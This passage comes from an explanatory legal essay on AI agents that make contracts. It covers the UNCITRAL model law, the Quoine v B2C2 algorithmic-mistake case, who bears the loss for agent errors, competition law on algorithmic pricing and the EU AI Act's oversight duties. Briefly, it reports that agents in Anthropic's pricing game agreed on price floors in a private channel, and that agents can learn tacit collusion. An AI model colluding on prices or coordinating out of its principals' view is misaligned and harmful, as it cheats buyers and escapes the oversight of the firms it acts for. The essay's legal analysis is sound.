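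No country appears to have enacted this model law yet. UNCITRAL's (2026) status table of 1 September has no column for it, and the 2025 enactments listed in UNCITRAL's (2026) annual report are all of other model laws. Mauritius comes closest with an act, published in May, that recognises contracts formed through "automated message systems" (Government Gazette of Mauritius, 2026), but that term comes from an older UN convention from 2005. More countries may follow, because the Commonwealth has drafted its own model law to help its members adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

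### Ten bitcoin for one ether

The leading case on mistakes between two trading programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the market-making trades there, always offering to buy and sell to keep the market going.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. By 19 April few offers were left, and Quoine's system flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

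The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its prices on other traders' offers. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running when there were too few offers to work from. In 13 trades at roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

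Quoine's terms described a completed order as "irreversible". A notice on its website warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge held that the notice wasn't part of the contract. The appeal judges agreed that no term allowed the reversal. A company that wants a right to cancel trades at absurd prices should therefore put it in the contract that both sides accept.

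Quoine also argued that the trades were void because its customers had been mistaken about the price. In Singapore, this defence depends on what the other side knew. B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, so the trial judge looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote it. Boonen knew the program might offer ether at 10 bitcoin but never considered it a real possibility that anybody would accept. The judge called his programming opportunistic but not sinister.

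On appeal, the majority extended the period in which the programmer's knowledge counts to the moment of the trade. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and acted to take advantage of that. Boonen did not meet this test, so the trades stood and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them.

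One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he thought a court could set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would find it obvious that a fundamental error had occurred. Anybody who knew the market rate would surely have recognised a price 250 times higher as an error. The majority's approach gives certainty to a trader that has already resold what it bought, but a trader has little legitimate reason to rely on a price so far from the market rate.

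### Whose knowledge counts when a model sets the price?

The Court of Appeal considered it important that B2C2's program was deterministic. A person had typed the number 10 into it, and a court could ask him why. When a language model chooses the price, no person has entered that figure. The model's developer does not know about the order for parts, the vendor wrote general instructions, and the buyer only asked for a good price.

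Suppose the manufacturer's agent accepts the offer of $9.00 a case. If a court asks only what these people foresaw, it will probably find that none of them expected a supplier to confuse cases with parts. The supplier would then lose $75,000 on a mistake that any buyer would have spotted.

The agent's log might show that the model's written reasoning identified it. A court would then have to decide whether that reasoning counts as the company's knowledge. According to the guide, UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a company's state of mind when it contracts through software, for example from the software's design and the circumstances of its use, but dropped the idea and left the matter to judges.

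The majority's test also gives companies an incentive not to supervise their agents. A company can lose a deal if someone there notices the other side's mistake before the contract forms and lets the program continue in order to exploit it. A person watching the agents is more likely to notice, so a company may be in a stronger legal position if nobody watches. The test also considers what the programmer should have known, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

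Mance's test suits language models better because it doesn't require finding a person who knew. It resembles UNCITRAL's optional article and the American test of whether the other side had reason to know of the mistake. But none of these tests would help much with a plausible error, such as the price of $10.40.

### Who pays for the mistake?

In a state that has adopted the 1999 act, none of the 186 deals in Anthropic's office market would be invalid merely because no person had approved them. The law of mistake, fraud and competition applies to agents' deals too. Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet" is therefore too strong. But there is still no law written for the relationship between an agent and its user, such as rules on how carefully the agent must bargain, when it must ask the user, and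 whose knowledge counts.

A human broker who exceeds the client's instructions may be personally liable to the other side, but software has no money or legal personality, so the loss falls first on the company that used it. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors for identifying that company when it isn't obvious, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A manufacturer that hires a vendor to run its negotiations would normally count as the user under all three factors, unless the vendor controlled the settings.

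If the supplier's agent has seen a signed mandate limiting the manufacturer's agent to $100,000, and then accepts an order for $103,000, the manufacturer can argue that the supplier knew the order was unauthorized. That argument is much weaker if the limit existed only in the manufacturer's own code.

The manufacturer may then try to recover its loss from the vendor. The model law doesn't affect such claims, so they depend mainly on the contract between the two companies. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. With a cap of $120,000, the company that lost $960,000 overnight would bear at least $840,000 itself. For a company buying a negotiating agent, this cap is worth negotiating as carefully as the price. The supplier usually has no contract with the manufacturer's vendor, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses without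 one, unless the vendor committed fraud or a similar wrong.

Recent statutes help only a little. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software. However, only individuals can claim under them, for harm such as injury or damaged property, so a manufacturer that overpaid for parts can't use them. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

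Courts have begun to consider software vendors' liability in other fields. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that a software company's screening tools discriminate. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that the company could be liable as an agent of the employers that used the tools, and in May 2025 allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action. The 2024 ruling is only a limited guide to procurement because it rests on employment statutes that cover employers' agents.

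Even a good legal claim may not be worth pursuing. A company that overpaid by $5,000 on each of 2,000 orders would have to prove its case separately against each supplier, and legal fees could easily exceed $5,000 per order. For small contracts, an agreed procedure for correcting errors is more useful than a right to sue. The procedure could be a cancellation window or a formula for repricing when an index publisher corrects a figure.

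### When rivals charge the same price

Competition law offers a different remedy when suppliers coordinate. If two suppliers agreed to charge $10.00 each for parts that would otherwise cost $9.00, the manufacturer overpaid by $10,000 on its order of 10,000 parts. Under US federal law, a direct customer can sue for three times the overcharge, or $30,000. These damages compensate the manufacturer without undoing the deal, so it keeps the parts.

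If both suppliers charged $10.00 because each expected the other to match any cut, the manufacturer would normally recover nothing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US rule against cartels, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and EU law similarly requires an agreement or a concerted practice. A court would also struggle to write an order against such tacit collusion, because the court would have to either tell each supplier to ignore its rival's prices or decide the right price itself. Agents that learn to avoid price wars without communicating can therefore legally cause much of the harm that a cartel does.

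Price fixing is illegal even when software carries it out. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to implement their agreement. If suppliers' agents agreed on price floors in a private channel, as agents did in Anthropic's pricing game, a court would have good reason to attribute that agreement to the suppliers, just as it attributes the agents' contracts to the suppliers. Criminal charges would be harder to prove if nobody at the suppliers intended the agreement or knew about it.

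A shared pricing tool can connect competitors that are not otherwise connected. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data that it used to recommend rents to all of them. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement with no fine or admission of wrongdoing. RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and would train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. It would also accept a monitor and change features that discouraged rent cuts. In a separate class action, more than two dozen defendants agreed in 2025 to pay over $140 million.

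Using the same software isn't illegal in itself. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had independently licensed the same pricing software. That case didn't involve the pooling of confidential data alleged against RealPage. Two suppliers whose agents merely run on the same language model look more like those hotels, but a vendor that used one supplier's current secret discounts to advise its competitor would look much more like RealPage.

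California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, restricts common pricing algorithms, which it defines as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The definition also covers recommendations, so a negotiating agent could qualify even if a person makes the final offer. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or while coercing someone to adopt its recommendations. A vendor that punished suppliers for overriding the algorithm's prices could therefore break the law without any conspiracy between them.

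AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a lawsuit under California's competition law. A customer must plausibly allege an agreement but need not include facts that tend to rule out that the sellers acted independently. This matters for private negotiations because the best evidence is probably in the agents' logs and the vendor's data, which a customer can usually demand only after its case survives a motion to dismiss. But the statute doesn't ban parallel pricing by separate agents, so two suppliers that each avoid undercutting the other may still be acting legally.

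### Does Europe require a person?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. But a system is high-risk only if it falls into a listed category, such as hiring, credit scoring or safety components of certain products. Bargaining with another company over the price of parts isn't on the list, however much money is involved.

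The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules, which will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay makes no difference to most procurement agents, because the oversight duty wouldn't have applied to them.

The list includes AI that recruits people or makes decisions affecting the terms of their work, so its boundary could matter in freight. An agent that negotiates a rate with a haulage company is probably outside the list, but one that selects individual drivers and sets their conditions may be inside it. The act separately requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. That rule would help a salesperson at a small supplier, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise the buyer's agent.
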